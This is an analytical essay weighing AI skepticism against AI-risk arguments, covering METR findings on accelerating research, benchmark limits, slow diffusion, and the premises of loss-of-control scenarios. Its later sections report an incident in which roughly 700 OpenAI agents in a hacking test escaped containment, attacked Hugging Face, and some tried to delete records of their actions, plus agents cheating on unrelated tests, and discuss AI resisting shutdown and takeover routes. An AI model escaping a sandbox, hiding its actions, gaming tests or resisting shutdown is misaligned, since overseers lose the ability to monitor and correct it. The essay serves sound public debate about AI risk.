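Another METR study addresses how much of the progress comes from scaling. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. They estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in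 the research itself, but called this estimate very uncertain.

This result warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. The comparison also uses an index of easily checked tasks, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts the result but notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore relies on models that outsiders can't test.

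If METR is right, Marcus was wrong that AI progress was slowing but had a point about how to speed it up. He said the field needed new approaches as well as more data and chips, and much of the recent acceleration seems to come from better research. LLMs helped with that research, however, which fits his views less well.

Money may still limit AI progress. Marcus cites a report that a single family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. If each generation costs several times as much as the last, investors may stop funding new models before the technology stops improving. METR's researchers saw no evidence of a major obstacle in computing, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but said they weren't confident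 of this.

### High scores and useful work

All of the results above come from tests or from problems with definite answers, which leads to a third argument:

1. The main evidence that AI is improving quickly comes from benchmarks.
2. Benchmarks favor tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check.
3. Much valuable work has neither.
4. So AI is less useful than its scores suggest.

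In the slides for a talk called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that AI is less significant than claimed. An AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. He also distinguishes capability from reliability, since a system that can do a task sometimes may be useless to someone who needs it done every time. He recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasters now project decades of growth for the profession. Narayanan suggests that this may be because a job is more than a bundle of tasks, not because researchers have identified some ability in which radiologists still beat AI.

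Someone impressed by the benchmarks can accept all of this and reply that a biased measure may still show a real trend. If AI is only a tenth as useful as its scores imply, and that ratio stays the same, its usefulness still doubles whenever the scores imply a doubling. At METR's current pace of 3.6 months per doubling, a tenfold exaggeration would make the forecasts about a year too early. To show that AI will matter much less than people expect, a skeptic needs evidence that the exaggeration is growing, or that AI isn't improving at all at some kinds of work.

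Faults in benchmarks can push scores up or down, so they don't settle whether AI is less significant than claimed. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found in an audit that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which would lower scores. The audit is a good reason to distrust small differences between models on this test, but it doesn't show whether models are better or worse at programming than their scores indicate.

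MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. One natural explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it, so faster coding just leaves more code waiting for them. A 30% increase is still large by the standards of most industries, but it is much smaller than one would guess from the amount of code.

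Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. Mint reports that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In informal polls that October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things over different periods, so the ratios between them aren't meaningful, but they do show that lines of code would be a misleading measure of Anthropic's progress.

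People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so they may no longer slow programmers down. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

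The best evidence that AI lags behind on some kinds of work comes from METR's November update. The researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to use for work like this because it may take a long time to find out whether an answer was good, and people may disagree. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the new kind of test.

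In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and practice is growing. Using data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI, he finds that real work is messier than the benchmarks and that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in it. From June to October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. If this continues, it would answer the challenge above, because the benchmarks would be overstating how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

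Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, however, and Naam says Anthropic hasn't released figures of the same quality. He also calls the real-world abilities impressive and objects mainly to using the charts as evidence that superintelligence is imminent.

### How slowly capable technology spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fullest version of the last argument in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades:

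1. A technology changes society when people put it to use, not when somebody develops it.
2. To be widely used, it must pass through several stages, each with its own limits on speed.
3. Many of those limits lie outside the technology, so improving the technology doesn't remove them.
4. So AI's economic effects will be gradual even if its capabilities improve quickly.

Invention means developing new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation means turning them into products, and diffusion means getting people and organizations to use those products and adapt to them. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. Training the next LLM is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool in large numbers is diffusion. In his slides, Narayanan splits diffusion in two:

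| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | LLMs | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of people working with and without the product | Turning a capability into something reliable |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn; safety |
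| Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Reorganizing firms; changing laws and norms |

Electric power is the standard example of slow adaptation. At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained far more after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine could have its own motor, but the rebuilding took decades.

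Many readers took the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 as support for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor said these readers had misunderstood it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept their view. They also reject the label "AI skeptics," which they think would fit them only inside "the Silicon Valley bubble." They say they expect rather large effects compared with most economists who study AI and labor.

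Their word "normal" has annoyed people with very different views. Watters (2026), whose talk was called *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, is one of Riley's skeptics of AI in education. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, replied from the other direction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. (The two groups of authors have since published a joint essay about where they agree.)

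The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the most cautious users, and that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. Their essay cited a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and argued that safety concerns rightly slow adoption in medicine. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. These doctors could ask a chatbot about a treatment plan, as they might ask a colleague, without their hospital buying anything or training anyone. According to the reply, AI spreads faster than earlier technologies because it is so general, and so much like a person to work with, that it fits into most jobs without much preparation.

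Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this when they cited a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That's a good point, but the 76% figure has the opposite weakness, because it counts a doctor who asked one question the same as a doctor who asks fifty a day, and neither figure measures how many treatments changed.

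The deeper disagreement is about AI companies themselves. The AI Futures Project's argument requires AI developers to use AI to build better AI, until the systems are capable enough to get around obstacles elsewhere, for example by helping to cut red tape. This could happen even if some hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt AI. AI developers have few regulators to satisfy and know how to use their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important bottlenecks are external, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They point to American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

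A similar dispute concerns how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI has to learn many important skills by acting in the world, and that safety limits how fast it can do so, as with self-driving cars, which took two decades. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current systems need, which could change. This seems right about driving, but some knowledge takes time however clever the learner is, such as the results of a drug trial that follows patients for five years.

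METR's study of Anthropic supports the AI Futures Project on one point. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. That now looks too confident. A year later, Anthropic seems to have been moving at twice its former pace, largely because of AI, though its researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, so the loop is far from complete. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said that their case didn't depend on this question, since it concerns invention.

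Outside the AI companies, most of the evidence still suggests gradual change. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found slow but steady adoption among American firms, led by large companies and industries such as information technology. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites census figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, only 37% said AI was contributing to operating profit, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found no increase in that share since the previous year, although the share of very large firms expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27% to 40%.

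Lee Vinsel, who studies how people adopt technology, calls the way they have taken up generative AI so far completely normal, even boring. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he says that most people wait until a new tool is obviously useful and easy to use. He accepts that the technology works, and says we now know that AI tools are useful for historical research, but he still expects AI to spread in the ordinary way.

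These figures are consistent with more than one future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a lack of economy-wide gains could mean AI is slow to be useful, or that firms are in the early part of a "J-curve," paying to reorganize before they see the benefit. Electricity didn't raise measured productivity for decades either. Figures from before AGI may also be of little use in predicting the effects of a system that could solve its own deployment problems, if anyone builds one.

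Anthropic's revenue growth suggests faster change. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, it was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the past year. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that AI products are useless, unless many companies are wrong to spend so much on them.

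Revenue reflects what buyers hope AI will do, however, and some of it doesn't come from ordinary business use. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers who trained their models on Claude's answers. And $100,000 is a small sum for a Fortune 500 company, which could spend it on a trial that changes nothing.

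About $94 billion of Anthropic's reported $104 billion net loss over those nine months was a non-cash charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. Most of the loss therefore doesn't show that the business doesn't work. In the first half of the year, the company lost $693 million on its operations, compared with $2.1 billion a year before.

Marcus thinks the generative AI business is failing. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he cited missing profits, unreliable products and a 29% fall in Nvidia's share price over six months, though he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man* (2026), he wrote that the AI bubble appeared to have popped and wondered whether Anthropic could still sell its shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale that week, and Newsroom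 America relayed a description of it as a blockbuster.

Neither one successful sale nor the fall in Nvidia's shares settles whether the valuations are sound. Some of that fall followed the sudden resignation of the company's chief executive, which had little to do with whether AI is useful. In any case, share prices reflect the profits investors expect particular companies to make. If competition drives down the price of AI, as Marcus has long predicted, AI companies could lose money while their customers gain a great deal.

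### What the evidence has overtaken

It is wrong to say that LLMs can only repeat their training data, that they fail at every problem they haven't seen, that progress stalled after 2022, or that AI products are too poor for businesses to pay for. Skeptics who made these claims a few years ago had some evidence for them, but the claims are no longer defensible.

LLMs may still fall short of AGI because they lack reliability or judgment. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed. If that is still true after several more doublings of the time horizon, Marcus's and LeCun's skepticism will look much more credible. Whether models "really" understand anything is a separate open question. Scaling could also become unaffordable before it produces AGI, although a stall in spending would differ from the slowdown that Marcus described in 2024.

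The doubts about usefulness and speed have held up best. The amount of coding has risen much more than the amount of finished software, and the share of survey respondents who see an effect of AI on their profits hasn't grown. But both would also be expected early in a large and successful change. If AI is going to bring rapid transformation, releases, downloads and profits should start to catch up within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, and nothing that happened in 2026 rules that out.

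## What concern about AI risk claims, and how much capability it assumes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, but a technology that spreads slowly can still do a lot of damage. Concern about AI risk combines three judgments: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and what people should do about it. An opponent can disagree with any of them. Yampolskiy's 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism* includes a description of skeptics as people who doubt how likely the dangers are, how severe they would be, or whether it is practical to spend resources on safety research.

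Likelihood and severity have to be considered together, because a rare harm can still matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. That is roughly 490,000 people a week. The report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause such crises, but if they made even one in a hundred of these people worse, they would be harming nearly 5,000 people a week.

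Yampolskiy takes this kind of reasoning too far. He says that multiplying even the tiniest probability of superintelligence by the infinite value of the universe gives a result that counts against the skeptics. But multiplying by infinity makes every probability above zero equally alarming, so a danger with a one-in-a-trillion chance would be as urgent as one with a 50% chance. Nobody could use this calculation to decide whether to work on AI or on pandemics. People who are concerned about AI need to argue that the probability is high enough to act on.

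Concern is also different from fear. Yampolskiy collected the names that critics have given to worries about AI, including "technophobic," "paranoid," "AI anxiety" and "Frankenstein complex." These describe a state of mind, but an insurer can judge that a house is likely to flood without being frightened, and a nervous flyer can know that the plane is very safe. (Yampolskiy doesn't help when he complains that AI researchers lack "an adequate amount of fear.")

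People can also be concerned about AI risk without predicting doom. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who said in 2019 that there was a 90% chance of things going well by default. That is an optimistic estimate, but it leaves a 10% chance of things going badly, which is more risk than engineers would accept when opening a bridge.

### Dangers that need little capability, and dangers that need a lot

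Some harms come from systems that are fast but hardly intelligent. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example. Automated trading algorithms nearly bankrupted the financial firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. This is close to what Wiener feared in 1960.

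Weak systems can also be biased. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions that in 2024 Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable." Google took the feature offline. A system can also do harm by working well enough that people rely on it. In a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, within three months of starting to use AI, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumors without it.

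Misuse needs a little more capability, but the person supplies the goal, so the AI only has to do something that person couldn't easily do alone. Swoboda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fabio Urbina and others used an AI system for designing medicines to search for poisons instead. It generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. This was a demonstration by researchers, and a design on a computer is far from being a working weapon. But the system was a narrow tool for chemists, so someone could think LLMs are badly overrated and still worry about this kind of misuse.

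Ordinary crime requires even less capability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists misuse and crime among the risks that are already more pronounced in actual incidents. It also cites a warning by an international group of experts that AI is reducing the expertise needed to misuse biology. An AI skeptic can more easily dispute the warning about biology, since a model that gives unreliable laboratory advice might not help a would-be attacker much.

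Accidents with autonomous agents require a system that can pursue a task through many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in a closed environment with limited internet access. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to succeed at the test.

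The incident was larger than it first appeared. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that METR found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, instead of one or two. Some agents tried to delete or alter records of their actions. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* also reports that OpenAI admitted early signals could, in hindsight, have prompted it to respond sooner.

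The test was about hacking, so it isn't very surprising that the agents hacked something, and the incident is weaker evidence about agents that book travel or write reports. But OpenAI also found agents cheating on tests unrelated to hacking, including one with a spreadsheet, so the problem seems to go beyond hacking tasks. The agents were a long way from superintelligence, but less capable ones would probably have failed to get out. Making a system more capable can therefore make some accidents possible while preventing others.

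Concern about losing control to a superintelligence assumes the most capability. Swoboda and colleagues note that people who worry about this usually assume that someone will first build AGI or a more capable system.

But some accounts of existential risk from AI don't require superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken economic and political institutions until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Marcus's argument about the dangers of mediocre AI is another reason not to assume that only powerful systems matter. The accumulative account assumes less about AI's capabilities, but it assumes more about society because it has to explain why institutions that have recovered from a great deal in the past would fail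 to recover this time.

### The argument for loss of control

The argument has five premises:

1. It is possible to build AI much more capable than people. (Capability)
2. Someone will build it. (Capability, and also what people choose to do)
3. Its goals may differ from ours. (Danger)
4. If they do, people will not be able to correct it. (Danger, though it depends on how capable the AI is compared with people)
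5. The result would be catastrophic. (Danger)

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the argument for concern to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. AI might never become extremely powerful, because progress stalls or governments ban the research. Or it might become extremely powerful without destroying humanity, because its goals are acceptable or because people can catch and disable any system whose goals are not. An AI skeptic usually expects progress to stall, while an AI risk skeptic can expect powerful AI and still deny that it would destroy humanity.

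Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote one of the best-known versions of the argument for existential risk from AI. As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarizes it, the AI has to outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy, engineering and persuasion. It could still be bad at other tasks, such as writing novels, so finding something that AI still does badly isn't enough to refute the argument. An AI skeptic can reply, however, that strategy and persuasion are the tasks where weak judgment would show.

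The argument that someone will build such a system rests on its value. A company that automated research or engineering would earn enormous sums, and companies would worry that a competitor might do so first. This is a reasonable argument that people will try, but whether they succeed depends on the technical questions on which Marcus and the AI companies disagree.

The premise about goals starts from Wiener's point that it is hard to specify what we want. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate it with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Making a system more intelligent doesn't fix a badly specified goal. Many people who worry about AI accept the "orthogonality thesis," the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system could pursue a goal that no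 sane person would endorse.

The argument uses another of Bostrom's ideas, "instrumental convergence," to explain why people might not be able to correct the mistake, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have done if he had noticed in time. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. Whatever its final goal, an AI would usually be better placed to achieve it if it kept running, had more resources, became more capable and prevented anyone from changing its goals. MIRI's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would do best by turning everything available into computers and getting rid of people who might interfere. It wouldn't hate anyone, and it would need no desire for power except as a means of calculating more digits.

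MIRI says this logic holds for almost any goal, but it seems much stronger for goals that an AI can never finish. An AI that had to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would always have more to do, while one that had to calculate only the first million would finish almost at once and gain very little from conquering the planet. MIRI refers readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for its answer to this objection. The objection limits the argument but doesn't defeat it, since companies will want AI to do open-ended things such as increasing profits.

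Swoboda and colleagues also include Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI would quickly gain its advantage over people. The argument doesn't strictly depend on this. If AI overtook people over 50 years, people might still be unable to correct it at the end, but they would have had much longer to find out what was wrong.

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that doomsday scenarios require a long series of events, and that if any one of them fails to happen, there is no apocalypse. He's right that each extra premise lowers the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a scenario depends on five premises, and each has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. A scenario can therefore depend on several doubtful premises and still be worth worrying about. To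 dismiss the danger, Shermer would have to show that at least one premise is very unlikely or that most of them are fairly unlikely.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. That is a good answer to someone who thinks AI is harmless, but it is little help in judging how likely this particular catastrophe is.

### Why the argument needs no early date

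The five premises include no timeline. MIRI wrote its article in reply to a 2014 discussion in which the physicist Lee Smolin complained that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the trend towards ever more powerful computer chips. The article cites a survey of the world's most-cited living AI scientists, whose median estimates were a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The article's author and Bostrom both thought AGI would probably come later than those estimates suggested. They still wanted more safety research because they thought the problem was harder than managing climate change and would take decades of preparation.

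Yampolskiy answers the objection that superintelligence is too far off to matter by arguing that making it safe may also take decades. If AGI arrives in 2070 and making it safe takes 40 years, the work has to start by 2030. Someone who is sure that AGI is 40 years away, and thinks safety will take just as long, could therefore be more worried than someone who expects AGI in ten years and thinks safety will take five. Yampolskiy adds that nobody can rule out superintelligence arriving earlier than expected.

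Other skeptics compare worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply that, since people are already spending huge sums on making AI more capable, the situation is more like planning to move to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

The computer scientist Michael Littman makes a better objection, which is that proposing specific safety mechanisms for AGI before anyone understands AGI is a bit like trying to design airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Early research could turn out to be useless if future systems work very differently from today's. But Littman accepts raising awareness and exploring the possibilities, so he objects to a kind of research rather than to concern about AI risk. His objection is also somewhat weaker now that researchers have agents to study, even if AGI turns out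 to be something else entirely.

A late date matters for deciding how much to spend this year and on what, but less for deciding whether the danger is real.

### Objections that accept powerful AI

Yampolskiy sorted the objections to AI risk into six categories:

| Category | Examples | Do they deny that AI will become very powerful? |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far off; today's AI problems should come first | Mostly no, though some say it will take a long time |
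| Technical | Superintelligence is impossible; AI can be just a tool; we can always turn it off | Some do |
| AI safety | Safety research can't be done today; AI can't be safe | No |
| Ethical | A superintelligence would be benevolent; let the smarter beings win | No |
| Biased | Most AI researchers aren't worried; safety researchers don't write code | No |
| Miscellaneous | Ordinary research will solve the problem; regulation will prevent it | No |

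The name "biased" makes a judgment part of the classification, and Yampolskiy's replies are often very short. But the list is useful because it shows how few of the objections depend on doubting AI's power. Most of those that do are in the technical category, which also includes objections that accept that AI could be powerful. Yampolskiy also observes that people who think superintelligence is impossible typically agree that it could be harmful if it existed, which means they reject only the premises about capability.

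**AI will remain a tool.** A navigation app is very good at finding routes but has no plans of its own. Perhaps AI could become far more capable and still only answer questions. LeCun has argued that people evolved to want resources and influence because these helped them survive, and that there is no reason to build such drives into AI. He thinks engineers good enough to build a powerful goal-driven robot would have to be extremely stupid to leave out obvious safeguards.

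Yampolskiy replies that the line between a tool and an agent is fuzzy and is likely to shift as tools gain abilities. It has already shifted to some extent, since companies sell agents to customers who want work done, not just advice. Instrumental convergence is meant to answer LeCun's point about drives, because a system could seek resources even if nobody had programmed it with a drive to do so. The Hugging Face incident gives this some support, since OpenAI's agents sought access to another company's systems in order to do well on a test OpenAI had given them.

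LeCun could fairly respond that one badly contained experiment doesn't show that good engineers can't build safeguards. If so, the safety of powerful AI depends on people choosing to build only tools or building very good safeguards. Someone concerned about AI risk would want them to do both.

**We can switch it off.** In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. Yampolskiy compares this with computer viruses, which are much simpler than advanced AI but hard to get rid of once they have spread. Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence would expect an attempt to shut it down, and could make copies of itself elsewhere or become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would do enormous damage. (They note that by 2023 Schmidt did see AI as an existential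 risk, though he was more worried about misuse than about superintelligence.)

Noticing is probably the harder of the two parts of Schmidt's question. Wiener's operator had a working off switch but didn't know it was time to use it. OpenAI was in a similar position in July, when it missed the early signals. However, investigators later worked out much of what the agents had done, and OpenAI said there was little evidence that agents had tried to thwart human reviewers. So the incident shows that people can be slow to notice what present systems are doing, but it doesn't show that people can't stop them. A superintelligence that could hide its actions from everyone is still an assumption.

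Even a reliable safeguard might eventually fail. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI vastly more powerful than themselves, and they point out that the relevant period is thousands of years. If people had a 99.9% chance of staying in control in any given year, independently of the other years, the chance of losing control at least once in 1,000 years would be about 63%. Safeguards would have to keep working throughout that time, but they might also improve, which would make the figure much lower.

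**The real problem is human frailty.** Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this argument from comments by critics in the media:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, ignorance or malice.
2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. They already have other good reasons to do so.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or an AI takeover.

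This argument is similar to Samuel's view that people were blaming computers for their own failings, and it is right about many cases. For example, better supervision at OpenAI might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face early, and recognizing this doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues question whether human failings are always necessary for a disaster. They suggest that several groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. A defender can reply that failing to check the combination was careless. But if every disaster counts as human frailty when traced back far enough, "reduce human frailty" is no more useful than "avoid disasters." More specific advice would require knowing which mistakes would be disastrous, and finding that out might mean studying the scenarios that people should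 ignore if the argument is right.

They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, especially if a superintelligence gives them only one chance. One reason for doubt is that Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. Still, the argument could work as a claim about how to spend money. If money for safety is scarce and better supervision saves more lives per dollar, supervision should be funded first. Someone would have to show this with actual costs, and it would affect only what people should do, because the argument's first step is compatible with a serious existential risk.

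**There will be chances to intervene.** Steven Pinker, a psychologist, has a short answer to the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful computer: "don't build one." Blake Richards and three other researchers gave a longer one, on which Swoboda and colleagues based much of their version:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off.
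2. At each checkpoint, people would have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people are able to prevent the threat.

Richards and his colleagues stress that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centers. They compare this to our dependence on the plants that produce our oxygen, and expect an intelligent machine to want to preserve us.

Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in any checkpoint after a superintelligence is built, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, and hack into weapons systems. Their argument is persuasive about manipulation and hacking, but it relies heavily on defining superintelligence as better than people at virtually everything. Even a very intelligent AI would need time to build a chip factory. As long as people run the factories and power plants, an AI that killed them would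 cut off its own supplies. This is only limited reassurance, since it gives the AI a reason to wait until it no longer needs people.

People concerned about AI risk have more confidence in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but stopping there requires people to recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Some abilities of advanced models have surprised their own developers. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause development for six months, and none of the leading companies did.

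The record since then is somewhat better. Fatimah reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic had to withdraw some of its models that month over concerns that hackers might use them. So people do sometimes intervene, even when it costs a company money. But these checks governed public access. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was still unreleased, so a review before public release would have come too late.

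Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer is good, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy remark that this is what the field of AI safety is trying to achieve. His argument shows that people could avoid the catastrophe, but people concerned about AI risk already believe that, since otherwise calling for action would be pointless. They disagree with Pinker about whether people will avoid it without being warned.

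**A superintelligence would care about us.** Mitchell told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that AI was very unlikely to get out of control and destroy humanity. She didn't believe that a superintelligent system would ignore human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. (Separately, she thought that such fears drew attention from more important problems.) Her view is more plausible for LLMs, which learn from human writing that says a great deal about right and wrong, than for an AI programmed only to calculate pi.

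Yampolskiy would reply with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can know what people value without acting on it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide the evidence, which suggests they went ahead even though they could tell that somebody would object. But these systems were not superintelligent, and their developers may learn to train better ones.

Mitchell also doubts that scaling LLMs will produce AGI, but her argument about values doesn't depend on that doubt. Someone who expected superintelligence next year could make the same argument and be just as unworried about its dangers.

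## How the two beliefs combine

Mitchell could be wrong about scaling and still be right that a superintelligence would respect human values. How dangerous someone thinks AI is depends on several judgments, including how capable AI will become. These judgments can be combined using elementary probability.

Let A be the arrival of AGI this century, by any method. Either A happens or it doesn't, so:

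P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A)

The vertical bar means "given," so P(catastrophe | A) is the probability of a catastrophe if AGI arrives. The table below applies the formula to two imaginary people, a believer in AGI and an AI skeptic, using invented numbers. In the last row, the skeptic changes her mind only about whether AGI will arrive.

| | P(A) | P(catastrophe given A) | P(catastrophe given not A) | P(catastrophe) |
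|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1.8% |
| Skeptic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| Skeptic, now expecting AGI | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 27.1% |

The believer is nearly sure that AGI will arrive but thinks it will almost certainly go well. The skeptic doubts that it will, but she is about twice as worried as he is because she thinks AGI would be very dangerous. The believer's position is a realistic one, since the forecasters whom Rosenberg and Karger called "AI skeptics" gave extremely capable AI a 90% chance and still thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

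The skeptic's doubt about AGI does matter, since her estimate is seven times as high without it (last row). For her, the formula simplifies to 1% + 29% × P(A). If she became certain that AGI would never arrive, her estimate would still be 1%, and she would have to put the chance of AGI below about 3% for her estimate to be as low as the believer's. All else being equal, doubt about capability therefore lowers the estimate of anyone who thinks AGI would make a catastrophe more likely, but it doesn't determine how high that estimate is.

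Evidence that changes one belief often affects the other too. Suppose the skeptic changes her mind because LLMs learn far more from human writing than she expected. She might lower her 0.3 because she decides that they have also learned human values, or raise it because she decides that companies are racing to build something they don't understand.

AI skepticism also differs from a low P(A), because P(A) covers AGI built by any method, while an AI skeptic may doubt only the current ones. Someone who thinks LLMs will never produce AGI but a better design will by 2060 should give A a high probability.

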